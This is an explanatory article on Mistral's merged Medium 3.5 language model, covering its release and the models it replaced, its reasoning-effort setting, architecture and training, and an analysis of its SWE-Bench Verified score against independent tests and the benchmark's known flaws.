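# Mistral Medium 3.5: Judging, Running and Replacing Mistral's Merged Model for Chat, Reasoning and Code

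## What Mistral released in April 2026 and which models it replaced

Mistral Medium 3.5 is a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue the text a user gives it. The French company Mistral AI released it on 29 April 2026 and made it the default in its chat assistant, Le Chat, and its coding tool, Vibe. It replaced three models that those products had used, one each for conversation, step-by-step reasoning and programming. Anyone can download it. The company's documentation page for the model, *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026), lists 31 October 2026 as its deprecation date and Mistral Large 4 as its replacement.

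Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind, and the other two came from Meta. Mistral is now Europe's most valuable AI developer, worth about €21 billion after Samsung bought a stake in September 2026. It has benefited because European governments want to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers. The company sells subscriptions to its assistant, installs models for large customers, and charges developers to use its models from their own programs through an API. It also gives away many of its models.

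### The basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It calculates the next token from all the tokens so far, adds it to the text and repeats. The calculation uses the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Medium 3.5 has 128 billion parameters. Its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, is about 256,000 tokens. The user's documents, the earlier conversation and the model's own output must all fit within that limit.

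Medium 3.5 is a dense model, meaning it uses all of its parameters to produce every token. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code into one* notes that this makes the model expensive to run, though simpler to operate. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model instead divides much of its network into separate blocks, called experts, and uses a small routing component to pick a few of them for each token. In *NVIDIA Partners With Mistral AI to Accelerate New Family of Open Models*, Briski described Mistral Large 3 as this kind of model, one that switches on only the parts with the most impact.

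Parameter counts are misleading unless the reader knows whether a model is an MoE. Mistral Small 4, which is one, has 119 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion per token. Medium 3.5 is barely larger but uses about 21 times as many per token. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, over five times as many as Medium 3.5, but only 41 billion are active, about a third of what Medium 3.5 uses. Activating fewer parameters reduces computation, but all the experts normally still have to be in memory because the next token may need any of them.

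A model has open weights when its maker lets anyone download the parameters. Users can then run the model on their own machines and train it further, subject to the licence. Customers of a closed model depend on the maker's servers or on a contract for a private installation.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Generating these extra tokens takes more computing power, which Axios' *Mistral debuts its first reasoning models* (2025) described as a trade for better accuracy. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop until a task is done. Each time through the loop, the model calls a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer, reads the result and chooses its next step. The software that supplies the tools and sets the limits is called the harness.

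### The separate models of 2025

The current generation of the chat line began with Medium 3 on 7 May 2025. It accepted images as well as text, and Mistral kept the weights closed. Customers could still run the model in their own environment with four or more GPUs, an option that Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, found more interesting than the price. Mistral had made its name with downloadable models, and VentureBeat reported that the company drew criticism for turning to closed ones such as Medium 3. Medium 3.1 followed on 12 August. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.1* (2025) describes the change only as improved tone and performance. The context window stayed at 128,000 tokens, the figure Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3* lists for the earlier version.

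On 10 June 2025, Mistral introduced reasoning models separate from its chat models. Mistral AI's *Magistral* (2025) announced Magistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters and open weights, and the stronger Magistral Medium, whose weights stayed closed. Le Chat gained a Think mode at the same time.

Magistral Medium was Medium 3 with further training, and the technical paper *Magistral* (2025) describes the method. Mistral used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It chose only problems that a computer could mark, which were mathematics problems with definite answers and programming tasks with tests. The model had to put its thinking between two markers and then give a solution. A response in the wrong format scored 0. One in the right format scored 0.1, plus 0.9 if the solution was correct and another 0.1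 if the model reasoned and answered in the language of the question. An overlong response lost up to 0.1.

The researchers put much of their effort into choosing the problems. When every attempt at a problem succeeds, or every attempt fails, the model has no better answer to learn from, so they removed the easiest problems and those it never solved. They kept 38,000 of 699,000 mathematics problems. The finished model scored 73.6% on the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, and 90% when its most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem was counted. The paper reports an improvement of nearly 50% over Medium 3 on single attempts.

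The paper also found that training the model only on text problems maintained or improved its handling of images, instructions and tool calls. If a chat model can learn to reason without losing its other skills, there is less reason to maintain separate chat and reasoning models. Mistral still kept the two apart for most of another year before merging them, and updated Magistral separately in July and September.

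Mistral's line of coding models, Devstral, started with a small model in May 2025. Devstral 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters and a 256,000-token context window, followed on 9 December. Mistral AI's *Introducing: Devstral 2 and Mistral Vibe CLI* (2025) announced it together with the first version of Vibe, a command-line coding agent that could search a project's files, edit several of them and run commands. Mistral also published a comparison in which human judges, hired through an outside firm, preferred Devstral 2 to the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 in 42.8% of cases and preferred DeepSeek V3.2 in 28.6%. The judges clearly preferred Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Devstral 2, and Mistral acknowledged that its model still trailed closed models.

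### Large 3, Small 4 and the first merger

Mistral released Large 3 on 2 December 2025, a week before Devstral 2. It was the company's biggest model at the time and its first mixture of experts since the Mixtral models of 2023 and 2024. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,000 NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Large 3 answered without a reasoning phase. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) said a reasoning version was coming soon, but the company's *Changelog* lists none up to late October 2026. So at the end of 2025, even Mistral's largest model did not cover all three of chat, reasoning and code.

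The first model to do so was Mistral Small 4. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (16 March 2026) presented a single model that combined the chat abilities of the Small line with Magistral's reasoning and Devstral's coding. It also took over image understanding from Pixtral, an older Mistral line. Small 4 introduced a reasoning effort setting that developers choose for each request, which makes such a merger practical. At "none" it replied in the style of the earlier Small 3.2, and at "high" it wrote about as much as a Magistral model.

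Medium 3.5 followed just over six weeks later with the same setting. Mistral calls it its "first flagship merged model"; Small 4 was the first merged model, but not a flagship. The two models are built very differently. For Medium 3.5, Mistral went back to a dense design, close in size to Devstral 2.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Type | Licence | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium 3 | 7 May 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Closed | Chat and general use |
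| Magistral Small | 10 June 2025 | 24 billion | Dense | Apache 2.0 | Reasoning |
| Magistral Medium | 10 June 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Closed | Reasoning |
| Medium 3.1 | 12 August 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Closed | Chat and general use |
| Large 3 | 2 December 2025 | 675 billion, 41 billion active | MoE | Apache 2.0 | General use, without reasoning |
| Devstral 2 | 9 December 2025 | 123 billion | Dense | Modified MIT | Coding agents |
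| Small 4 | 16 March 2026 | 119 billion, 6 billion active | MoE | Apache 2.0 | Chat, reasoning and coding |
| Medium 3.5 | 29 April 2026 | 128 billion | Dense | Modified MIT | Chat, reasoning and coding |

Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that permits commercial use by anyone. Medium 3.5's modified MIT licence makes exceptions for companies with large revenue.

### The announcement of 29 April

Mistral announced the model and two new services in one post, *Remote agents in Vibe. Powered by Mistral Medium 3.5*. The model entered public preview, which means anyone could use it but Mistral had not yet declared it final. Mistral had trained a new component for reading images of varying size and shape. Mistral reported strong coding results, including 77.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test built from 500 real bug reports.

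Mistral published the weights the same day on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Every earlier Medium model had been closed. heise online's *Mistral AI: New Medium 3.5 Language Model and Cloud Coding Agents* describes the intended customers as those who care more about European control over their data, low API costs and the option of hosting the model themselves than about the best benchmark scores.

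Vibe's remote agents ran coding sessions in Mistral's cloud instead of on the developer's computer. A developer could start several at once, from the command line or from a conversation in Le Chat, and leave them to work. Each ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could edit files and install software. At the end, it could open a pull request, a proposed change that a person reviews before it enters the project. Developers could also move a session already under way on a laptop to the cloud with its history intact. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor already offered similar services.

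Work mode, also a preview, added an agent for office tasks to Le Chat. It could gather material from email, calendar and documents in a single run, write a report from it, or draft replies to a full inbox. The links to those outside services, which Mistral calls connectors, were on by default. Le Chat asked for approval before sensitive steps such as sending a message. Both Work mode and the remote agents required a Pro, Team or Enterprise plan.

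*Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, the description Mistral AI published with the weights, gives the clearest list of the models that Medium 3.5 replaced. The new model replaced Medium 3.1 and Magistral in Le Chat, and Devstral 2 in the Vibe command-line tool. The list does not include Large 3 or Small 4.

These changes applied to Mistral's own products, and developers who called the older models through the API had somewhat longer to switch. On 22 May 2026 Mistral deprecated Medium 3 and Medium 3.1 in the API, marking them for retirement and advising against them for new work, and named Medium 3.5 as the replacement for both. At launch, Medium 3.5 cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, 3.75 times the $0.40 and $2 price of Medium 3 and Devstral 2. Users of Devstral 2 could avoid switching by downloading its weights and running it themselves, an option that users of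 the closed models lacked.

Sources give conflicting dates for the release. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0*, the company's legal page for the Medium family, gives 29 April, while the changelog gives 28 April. The announcement and its entry in Mistral AI's news feed are now dated 22 May 2026, although heise online covered the announcement on 30 April. On 28 May, Mistral relaunched its assistant as Vibe, with modes for work, code and chat. The chat mode preserved the old Le Chat.

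Reception at launch was mixed. The Decoder judged the dense design "a conservative call", easier to ship as one model but more expensive to run than the mixture-of-experts designs that DeepSeek and Qwen had adopted. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter welcomed a competitive model that fits into about 70 gigabytes when compressed, compared with around 400 for its rival GLM 5.1. The programmer antirez, a self-declared fan of Mistral, argued there that a dense model of this size was too slow for local use and too expensive to serve from the cloud.

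## How the merged model works and when to turn its reasoning on

Medium 3.5 uses the same parameters whether it answers immediately or reasons first. The only difference at the start is a short piece of text in the prompt, and the model learned during training which style of output should follow it.

A chat model receives one long string of tokens, so software first converts the user's messages into that string using a chat template, a small program that marks where each message begins and ends. Hugging Face user yujiepan reproduced the template for Small 4, the earlier merged model, in *mistral-small-4 / chat_template.jinja*. That template puts the developer's standing instructions first, then the list of tools, then a settings entry containing the reasoning effort, and finally the conversation. An apparent early draft of Medium 3.5's model card describes the same setting as the trigger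 for the new model's reasoning.

When the settings entry contains "high", the model begins its output with a block of reasoning, enclosed by two markers, and then gives the answer. The answer can use intermediate results from the reasoning. When the entry contains "none", the model answers directly, which saves the extra tokens.

If a request leaves the setting out, the template uses "none". The guide for SGLang, a program that serves models, confirms that Medium 3.5 produces no reasoning trace by default. Mistral recommends "high" for agents, so a developer who forgets the setting may run an agent without the recommended reasoning.

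### The same request with and without reasoning

*Reasoning*, part of Mistral AI's API documentation, uses a family puzzle as its sample request. John is one of four children. The first sister is 4, and next year the second sister will be twice as old as the first. The third sister is two years older than the second and half the age of her older brother. The model has to work out John's age.

The first sister turns 5 next year, so the second turns 10 and is 9 now. That makes the third 11 and John 22. Someone who hastily doubles the first sister's current age gets 8, then 10, and then 20, which is wrong. A trace lets the model work out the 9 and the 11 before it answers.

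Mistral's sample sends the puzzle to Small 4. A developer can send it to Medium 3.5 by changing the model name to `mistral-medium-3-5`, and can then compare the two modes by changing `reasoning_effort` and the sampling settings.

| | `reasoning_effort="none"` | `reasoning_effort="high"` |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.0 to 0.7, depending on the task | 0.7 |
| Top-p | Unset, or 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Content returned by Mistral's API | A plain string with the answer | A list with the reasoning trace first and the answer second |
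| Typical tasks | Chat, extraction, simple instructions | Coding, research, mathematics, agents |

The change from a string to a list can break an application that expects only text. Streaming, where the API sends the response piece by piece, mixes the two formats. Mistral AI sends lists while the model is reasoning, then one list containing the end of the trace and the start of the answer, then plain strings. Servers that companies run themselves use other formats. vLLM, another program for serving models, puts the trace in a separate field called `reasoning`, according to its recipe for Medium 3.5.

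In a longer conversation, the application has to resend the earlier messages with each new request. Mistral tells developers to include the old reasoning traces, because removing them saves tokens but significantly lowers the quality of later answers. Many developers would otherwise store only the answer, since that is all the user reads.

### Temperature and top-p

Before choosing a token, the model scores every candidate. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours higher-scoring tokens. At temperature T, the probability of a token with score z is proportional to e^(z/T).

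Suppose one candidate scores 1 point higher than another. At a temperature of 1, it is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. At 0.7 it is about 4.2 times as likely, and at 0.1 about 22,000 times. At 0 the software always picks the candidate with the highest score.

At a top-p of 0.95, the software keeps the most probable candidates for the next token until their probabilities add up to at least 95%, and discards the rest. Without this cutoff, even rare bad draws would have many chances to occur, because a reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens.

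Mistral AI recommends staying close to these values with "high" but experimenting with "none", where lowering the temperature makes answers more direct and raising it makes them more creative. Its sample code uses 0.1 for "none". For reasoning, LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, also suggests sampling only from the 20 most likely tokens. Mistral's model card doesn't include this limit.

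### When reasoning is worth the wait

Mistral recommends "high" for complex prompts and for agents, particularly coding agents. LM Studio adds research and mathematics, and suggests "none" for quick replies, chat, extraction and simple instructions. These recommendations make sense given how the trace works. Copying an invoice number out of a document takes hardly any intermediate steps, but finding the cause of a software fault takes many, and an early mistake can spoil the rest.

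Reasoning makes the user wait. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, measured a delay of about 25 seconds before the first token of Medium 3.5's answer and an output speed of 145 tokens per second. At that speed, the model could write roughly 3,600 tokens before the answer starts. The delay is tolerable in a coding job that runs for several minutes, but irritating in a customer chat.

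The trace can also use up the tokens needed for the answer. Vercel, which passes developers' requests to many model providers, counts reasoning tokens towards the maximum output a developer sets. Microsoft's Azure catalogue lists an output limit of 4,096 tokens for Medium 3.5. One of Mistral's sample scripts turns reasoning on but limits output to 1,024 tokens, which may be too few to reach an answer on a hard problem. Developers who switch to "high" should raise any limit they chose for short replies.

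### There is no "low" setting

Mistral's model card gives only two reasoning settings, "none" and "high", and its sample code stops with an error if a developer enters anything else. According to vLLM's recipe, the chat template also rejects other values. Some secondary reports get the settings wrong. The AI bench (2026), for example, describes a choice between "low" for fast chat and "high" for long reasoning.

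The confusion is understandable, because Vercel offers developers one scale for all providers, with values such as "minimal", "low" and "medium", and translates their choice into whatever the model supports. Mistral's programming libraries also list values that only some of the models on its API accept. Mistral Large 4, which replaced Medium 3.5, does have "low", "medium" and "high", but not "none", because it always reasons.

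### The architecture and the vision encoder

The text part of Medium 3.5 is a conventional transformer, the design behind most current language models. It has 88 layers, according to NVIDIA's guide to training the model. Each token enters as a list of 12,288 numbers, and every layer updates the list in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward step processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list into scores for the possible next tokens.

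Each attention step has 96 heads, which capture different relationships in the text. A head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each earlier token's value to use. In Medium 3.5, each group of 12 heads shares one set of keys and values, so for each processed token a server stores 8 sets per layer instead of 96. The KV cache, the memory that holds these sets, is therefore one-twelfth the size it would be if each head had its own.

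The model also encodes the order of the tokens by rotating pairs of numbers in the queries and keys, with larger angles for later positions. The published settings give an original length of 4,096 tokens and a scaling factor of 64, which multiply to the full context window of 262,144 tokens. The scaling method, YaRN, slows some of the rotations so that distant positions produce angles similar to those the model learned on shorter texts.

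Images first go through the vision encoder, a separate 48-layer network that Mistral trained from scratch. It divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The largest image it accepts, 1,540 by 1,540 pixels, yields 110 rows of 110 patches, or 12,100. The model then combines each block of four neighbouring patches, which leaves 3,025 positions for the text part to process. A small component called the projector converts these positions into lists of 12,288 numbers, like those that represent text.

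The encoder records the row and column of each patch, so it can handle a long receipt or a wide diagram without stretching it into a square. An image of 1,400 by 280 pixels gives 100 by 20 patches and takes up 500 positions after combining. A developer who published a compressed version of the model measured the encoder at 4.65 GiB with 16 bits per parameter, which is about 2.5 billion parameters, or 2% of the model.

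Medium 3.5 may not be strong at reading images, despite its newly trained encoder. The apparent early draft of the model card lists image performance below that of competitors as a known limitation, but the published card omits this warning. A buyer who mainly wants to process scans or charts should test the model on them separately.

### What "merged" reveals about the training

When Mistral AI announced a merged model, it described what the model can do but not how the company made it. "Merging" also has a narrower technical meaning.

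In that narrower sense, merging means averaging the corresponding parameters of several trained specialist models. The models must share an architecture and were usually trained from the same starting model. If a weight is 0.2 in the chat model, 0.5 in the reasoning model and 0.8 in the coding model, it becomes 0.5 in the merged model.

A common variant works with the changes that each specialist made to the starting model:

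merged = start + a × (chat − start) + b × (reasoning − start) + c × (coding − start)

The engineer tries different values for a, b and c and keeps the combination that does best on tests. This takes far less computing power than training. But if two specialists changed the same weight in opposite directions, the changes partly cancel out, and both skills may suffer.

The alternative is to train one model on all three kinds of work. The developers mix ordinary conversations, reasoning problems and coding sessions, and label each example with the appropriate reasoning effort. They can then add reinforcement learning of the kind Mistral used for Magistral. This approach costs much more, and too much of one kind of example can weaken the other skills. Specialist models may still be useful, because their best answers can become training examples for the merged model.

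Mistral has confirmed neither method. NVIDIA's page for its hosted version lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as undisclosed. The Azure catalogue calls Medium 3.5 "fully merged" and says it unifies three model families, but does not explain how.

NVIDIA's training guide states that the text part of Medium 3.5 uses the same backbone as Devstral 2, so averaging its weights with Devstral 2's would at least be possible. Mistral has not published the dimensions of Medium 3.1 or Magistral Medium, so outsiders cannot tell whether their weights could be averaged too. Anyone can download Devstral 2 and Medium 3.5 and compare the weights. Very similar weights would suggest a common ancestor, but would not show what Mistral did afterwards.

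Mistral most likely trained Medium 3.5 on a mixture of tasks, perhaps after averaging some earlier models. Averaging alone could not have produced the finished model, because the new vision encoder needed training. The reasoning setting also suggests joint training. Training on examples labelled "none" and "high" would make the model respond to the setting, whereas averaging a model that always reasons with one that never does would not do so by itself.

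### One merged model or several specialists

For a company that runs its own models, the main advantage of merging is simplicity. The AI bench points out that covering chat, reasoning and code previously meant keeping three models loaded. It also required a router to decide which model should handle each request. A router can pick the wrong model, and a conversation that begins with a casual question may need a different one when it turns into debugging. With Medium 3.5, the application only has to change the reasoning effort.

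Changing the reasoning setting in the middle of a conversation may create extra work for the server. Servers reuse calculations from the last request for the part of the prompt before the first change. Small 4's template puts the reasoning setting before all the messages, so if Medium 3.5 keeps this order, changing the setting forces the server to process the whole conversation again. Choosing one setting for each conversation or task may take less compute.

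Even so, a switch is more flexible than what Mistral offered before. Its dedicated reasoning models always had reasoning on, and Mistral recommended a special system prompt for them. They produced a trace even for a simple question, unless the application sent it to another model. The Decoder sees Medium 3.5 as part of a wider industry move from separate reasoning models to a setting on each query.

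Tessl (2026) argued after the release of Small 4 that a dedicated reasoning or coding model can still be more predictable or better tuned for its task. The concern also applies to Medium 3.5, because all its skills share the same parameters and training examples that reward short answers can work against those that reward long ones.

Mistral's comparison with Devstral 2 shows no such loss in coding. The company reports that Medium 3.5 beats its earlier Devstral models on every benchmark, including SWE-Bench Verified. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of merging, because Medium 3.5 came out almost five months after Devstral 2 and can write a reasoning trace before it acts. A specialist coding model with the same newer training might have done better.

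The model card claims better reasoning than in Mistral's earlier models but gives no score for Magistral. Mistral did compare Small 4 with the Magistral models in internal tests, and Small 4 matched or beat them when its reasoning was on, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's new Small 4 model punches above its weight*.

Independent results help fill the gap. Design for Online's *Mistral* and *Magistral Medium 1.2* reproduce scores, mostly from Artificial Analysis, for Medium 3.5 and the September 2025 version of Magistral Medium. The Medium 3.5 scores are preliminary.

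| Test | Magistral Medium 1.2 | Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.9% | 74.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions across many subjects) | 9.6% | 12.8% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 39.2% | 39.6% |
| Long-context reasoning | 51.3% | 61% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 43% | 68.8% |
| TerminalBench Hard (agent tasks on a command line) | 12.9% | 33.3% |
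| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 52% | 94.2% |

Medium 3.5 is far better at following instructions and using tools than Magistral, which is seven months older. On graduate-level science and scientific programming, it leads by less than one percentage point. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gap there is about two questions. Merging does not seem to have damaged Magistral's reasoning, but most of the improvement is in the model's work as an agent, which fits Mistral AI's description of it as optimised for agents and coding.

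The table has no mathematics test, even though competition mathematics was central to Magistral's training. Magistral Medium 1.2 scored 82% on the 2025 AIME, but the Medium 3.5 listing has no AIME result to compare with it. Anyone who relied on Magistral for mathematics should try their own problems on Medium 3.5 with reasoning set to "high" before assuming it is an improvement.

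## Interpreting the 77.6% score on SWE-Bench Verified

Mistral's main evidence that the merged model can write software is its 77.6% score on SWE-Bench Verified. Two days after the release, Vals AI, a company that tests language models, measured 64.7% on part of the same test. The difference could change whether a team chooses the model for coding.

### From bug report to pass or fail

The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a problem that was reported on GitHub, where the projects keep their code, and that the developers have since fixed. In one task, the username check in Django, a framework for building websites, accepted names that ended in a line break. The check used a search pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break.

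A run of this task goes as follows:

1. The harness copies Django's code, as it was before the fix, into an isolated container and gives the model the text of the report.
2. The model searches the code, edits it and runs commands. It cannot see the tests that will score its work.
3. The model submits a patch, a list of changed lines. Django's developers had replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text, in two places.
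4. The scoring software applies the model's patch and runs the hidden tests. Some of them failed on the old code and should now pass. Others passed before and must still pass, to show that the patch has broken nothing else.
5. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

SWE-Bench Verified scores each patch by running tests, and no one reviews the code. A clumsy fix that passes therefore counts as much as an elegant one, and a correct fix counts as a failure if the tests expect something else.

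The first version of the benchmark, from 2023, contained many unfair tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes one in which the patch had to reproduce the exact wording of a warning, which the developers had settled in a discussion the model could not read. In 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators set out to remove such tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 were kept, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

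### What a two-point lead is worth

A score of 77.6% means 388 solved tasks out of 500. If the 500 are a random sample of similar bugs, the standard error of the score is

√(0.776 × 0.224 / 500) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

The model's success rate on all such bugs would then probably lie within two standard errors of its score, between about 74% and 81%.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a score of 79.6%, or 398 tasks solved, ten more than Medium 3.5. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the difference depends only on tasks that one solved and the other failed. Suppose there were 60 of these, 35 solved only by Sonnet and 25 only by Medium 3.5. Chance alone typically shifts such a difference by about √60, or nearly eight tasks, so a lead of ten could plausibly be due to chance. The lead would be convincing only if the models disagreed on about 26 tasks or fewer,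 which is unlikely for two models from different companies that each fail more than 100.

Anthropic's figure is an average over ten trials at the highest effort setting. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but not the effect of which tasks were chosen. When Anthropic added a paragraph to the prompt telling the model to use its tools heavily and write its own tests first, the score rose by three tasks to 80.2%.

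### The rivals' own figures

In its announcement text, Mistral AI claims a lead over only two named models, its own Devstral 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B. The accompanying chart also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The Decoder read the chart as putting Medium 3.5 ahead on coding. But Anthropic's own figure for Sonnet 4.6 is higher, so the result is best read as a tie. Anthropic reported 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5, which is two fewer tasks solved than Medium 3.5.

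Developers who discussed the release on Hacker News disagreed about whether such ties in score carry over to daily work. simjnd thought they did, having switched entirely to open models without noticing a difference. Aurornis had tried many open models that supposedly matched Sonnet but had not yet found one that did in practice. nijave's experience was the same. In nijave's test, which asked an agent to find the cause of slow responses on a web service, only GLM-5 came close to Sonnet 4.5.

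The best closed models were clearly ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, scored 87.6%, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6, according to Noqta's (2026) report on Anthropic's launch. Opus 4.7 therefore solved 438 tasks, 50 more than Medium 3.5, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

GPT-5.5 came out a week later. The coding results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) include no SWE-Bench Verified score, because the company had stopped reporting the test two months earlier. Some reports still give the model 88.7%, and AI Tech Connect set that number beside Mistral's 77.6%. OpenAI did report 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same type, and listed Opus 4.7 at 64.3%. Neither Pro score is comparable with Mistral's Verified score.

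### Qwen3.6-27B, at a fifth of the size

The most awkward comparison for Mistral is with Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba released on 22 April, a week before Medium 3.5. Like Medium 3.5, it is dense, but it has only 27 billion parameters. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* reports a score of 77.2%, or 386 tasks, two fewer than Medium 3.5. The same post gives 76.2% for Qwen3.5 397B, the larger model that Mistral chose for its comparison.

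Noqta's *Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B Beats a 397B Model on Coding Benchmarks* compares the small model's 77.2% with 50.9% for the large one, but the 50.9% is the large model's score on SWE-Bench Pro. This mismatch increases the small model's lead from one point to 26.

A user on Hugging Face reported a much higher score in *90.0% on SWE-bench Verified using Qwen3.6-27B-FP8*. The user ran Alibaba's own weights, without further training, in a set of agent software that included Anthropic's Claude Code. Vals AI measured 70.0% with a bare harness, so the same weights have scored 70.0%, 77.2% and 90.0%.

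Mistral's 77.6% should be compared with the 77.2% that Qwen reported for Qwen3.6-27B, since each developer chose its own test conditions. Vals AI tested both models under the same conditions, and Qwen3.6-27B solved 350 tasks to Medium 3.5's 332. Neither gap is conclusive, but the two comparisons give a buyer no reason to think that Medium 3.5 fixes more Python bugs than a model about a fifth of its size.

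### Why Vals AI measured so much less

Vals AI published its first result on 1 May 2026, using only the SWE-Bench Verified tasks in its own combined index. Medium 3.5 solved 64.7% of them, compared with 35.3% for Mistral Large 3. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) also lists a run on all 500 tasks, in which Medium 3.5 solved 66.4%. That is 56 fewer tasks than Mistral reported, a gap about four times as large as chance would normally produce.

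Developers' scores tend to be higher than those of outside testers. The table compares the two for models whose developers published a figure.

| Model | Developer's figure | Vals AI, all 500 tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium 3.5 | 77.6% | 66.4% | 11.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.2% | 70.0% | 7.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 70.0% | 7.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 82.0% | 5.6 points |
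| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 77.4% | 2.2 points |

Medium 3.5 loses the most, and it no longer ties with Sonnet 4.6, which solved 55 more tasks in Vals AI's run. Of the other models in Mistral's chart, GLM-5.1 scored 76.4% and Kimi K2.5 70.0%. Another outside tester, Epoch AI, rated Sonnet 4.6 somewhat lower, at about 75% in *Claude Sonnet 4.6*.

The choice of tasks explains little of the gap for Medium 3.5, because the partial and full runs differ by only 1.7 points. The model's settings do not explain it either, because Vals AI called the model through Mistral's own API, with reasoning on and Mistral AI's recommended sampling settings.

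The harness is a stronger candidate. Vals AI runs the models in mini-SWE-agent, where the only tool is the command line, so the model has to find and change code with general commands such as `grep` and `sed`. Alibaba's internal harness adds a tool for editing files, and Mistral's Vibe has its own tools for searching and editing. A model trained with such tools may make more mistakes without them. But a harness with more tools doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and only 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. According to SWE-bench, the benchmark maintainers' site, even results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, because version 2 changed how models issue commands.

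The number of attempts can matter just as much. A model that samples its tokens at random may solve a task once and fail it the next time. If it solves a task half the time, averaging over many attempts gives it half a point, while a harness that makes five attempts and picks a successful one whenever there is one gives it the full point 97% of the time. A chart can show either result as a single percentage.

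Length limits also lower scores, because a model that runs out of tokens before it finishes the patch fails the task. Vals AI allowed Medium 3.5 up to 80,000 output tokens, while Alibaba gave its models a context window of 200,000 tokens. Long sessions can exceed such a window, so some harnesses summarise the earlier work. Mistral's suggested Vibe configuration for a self-hosted model does this at 168,000 tokens. The timing and content of the summary can determine whether the model still has a record of what it has already tried.

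Vals AI documents its harness, settings and output limit. Anthropic states its effort level and number of trials, and Alibaba describes its tools, temperature and context window. Mistral's announcement and model card give none of these details for the 77.6% score. The harness is the most likely main cause of the gap, given how much Qwen3.6-27B's score changed between harnesses, but no one can check this unless Mistral publishes its set-up. Until then, a team that plans to use Medium 3.5 outside Vibe should expect results closer to 66% than to 78%.

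Vals AI's results also break the tasks down by how long the fix should take a human engineer.

| Estimated time for an engineer | Tasks | Devstral 2 | Medium 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 80% | 79% | 87% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 56% | 62% | 75% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 26% | 33% | 50% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0% | 33% | 33% |

Medium 3.5 solved 18 more tasks than Devstral 2, which scored 62.8%. The whole gain came from the longer fixes. This supports Mistral's claim that the merged model is at least as good at coding as the specialist it replaced, although the improvement is modest. Medium 3.5 still fails on two-thirds of the fixes that should take an engineer one to four hours.

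### Why OpenAI gave up the test

On 23 February 2026, two months before Medium 3.5 came out, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-Bench Verified, which it had helped create. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of those, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. In 26, the tests checked behaviour that the task description never mentioned. The other seven had assorted faults.

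One task asks for a change to pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the task description. A model can fix the problem completely and still fail because it chose another name. A task from the mathematics library SymPy gives the model one bug report, but the tests cover three bugs because the original developers fixed all three at once.

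OpenAI's other objection was contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test material during training. The projects are public and popular, so their code, fixes and release notes are likely to be in any large collection of training text. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce some fixes or reports. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of the Django username task, reproduced the report and the change from `$` to `\Z`, including the line numbers.

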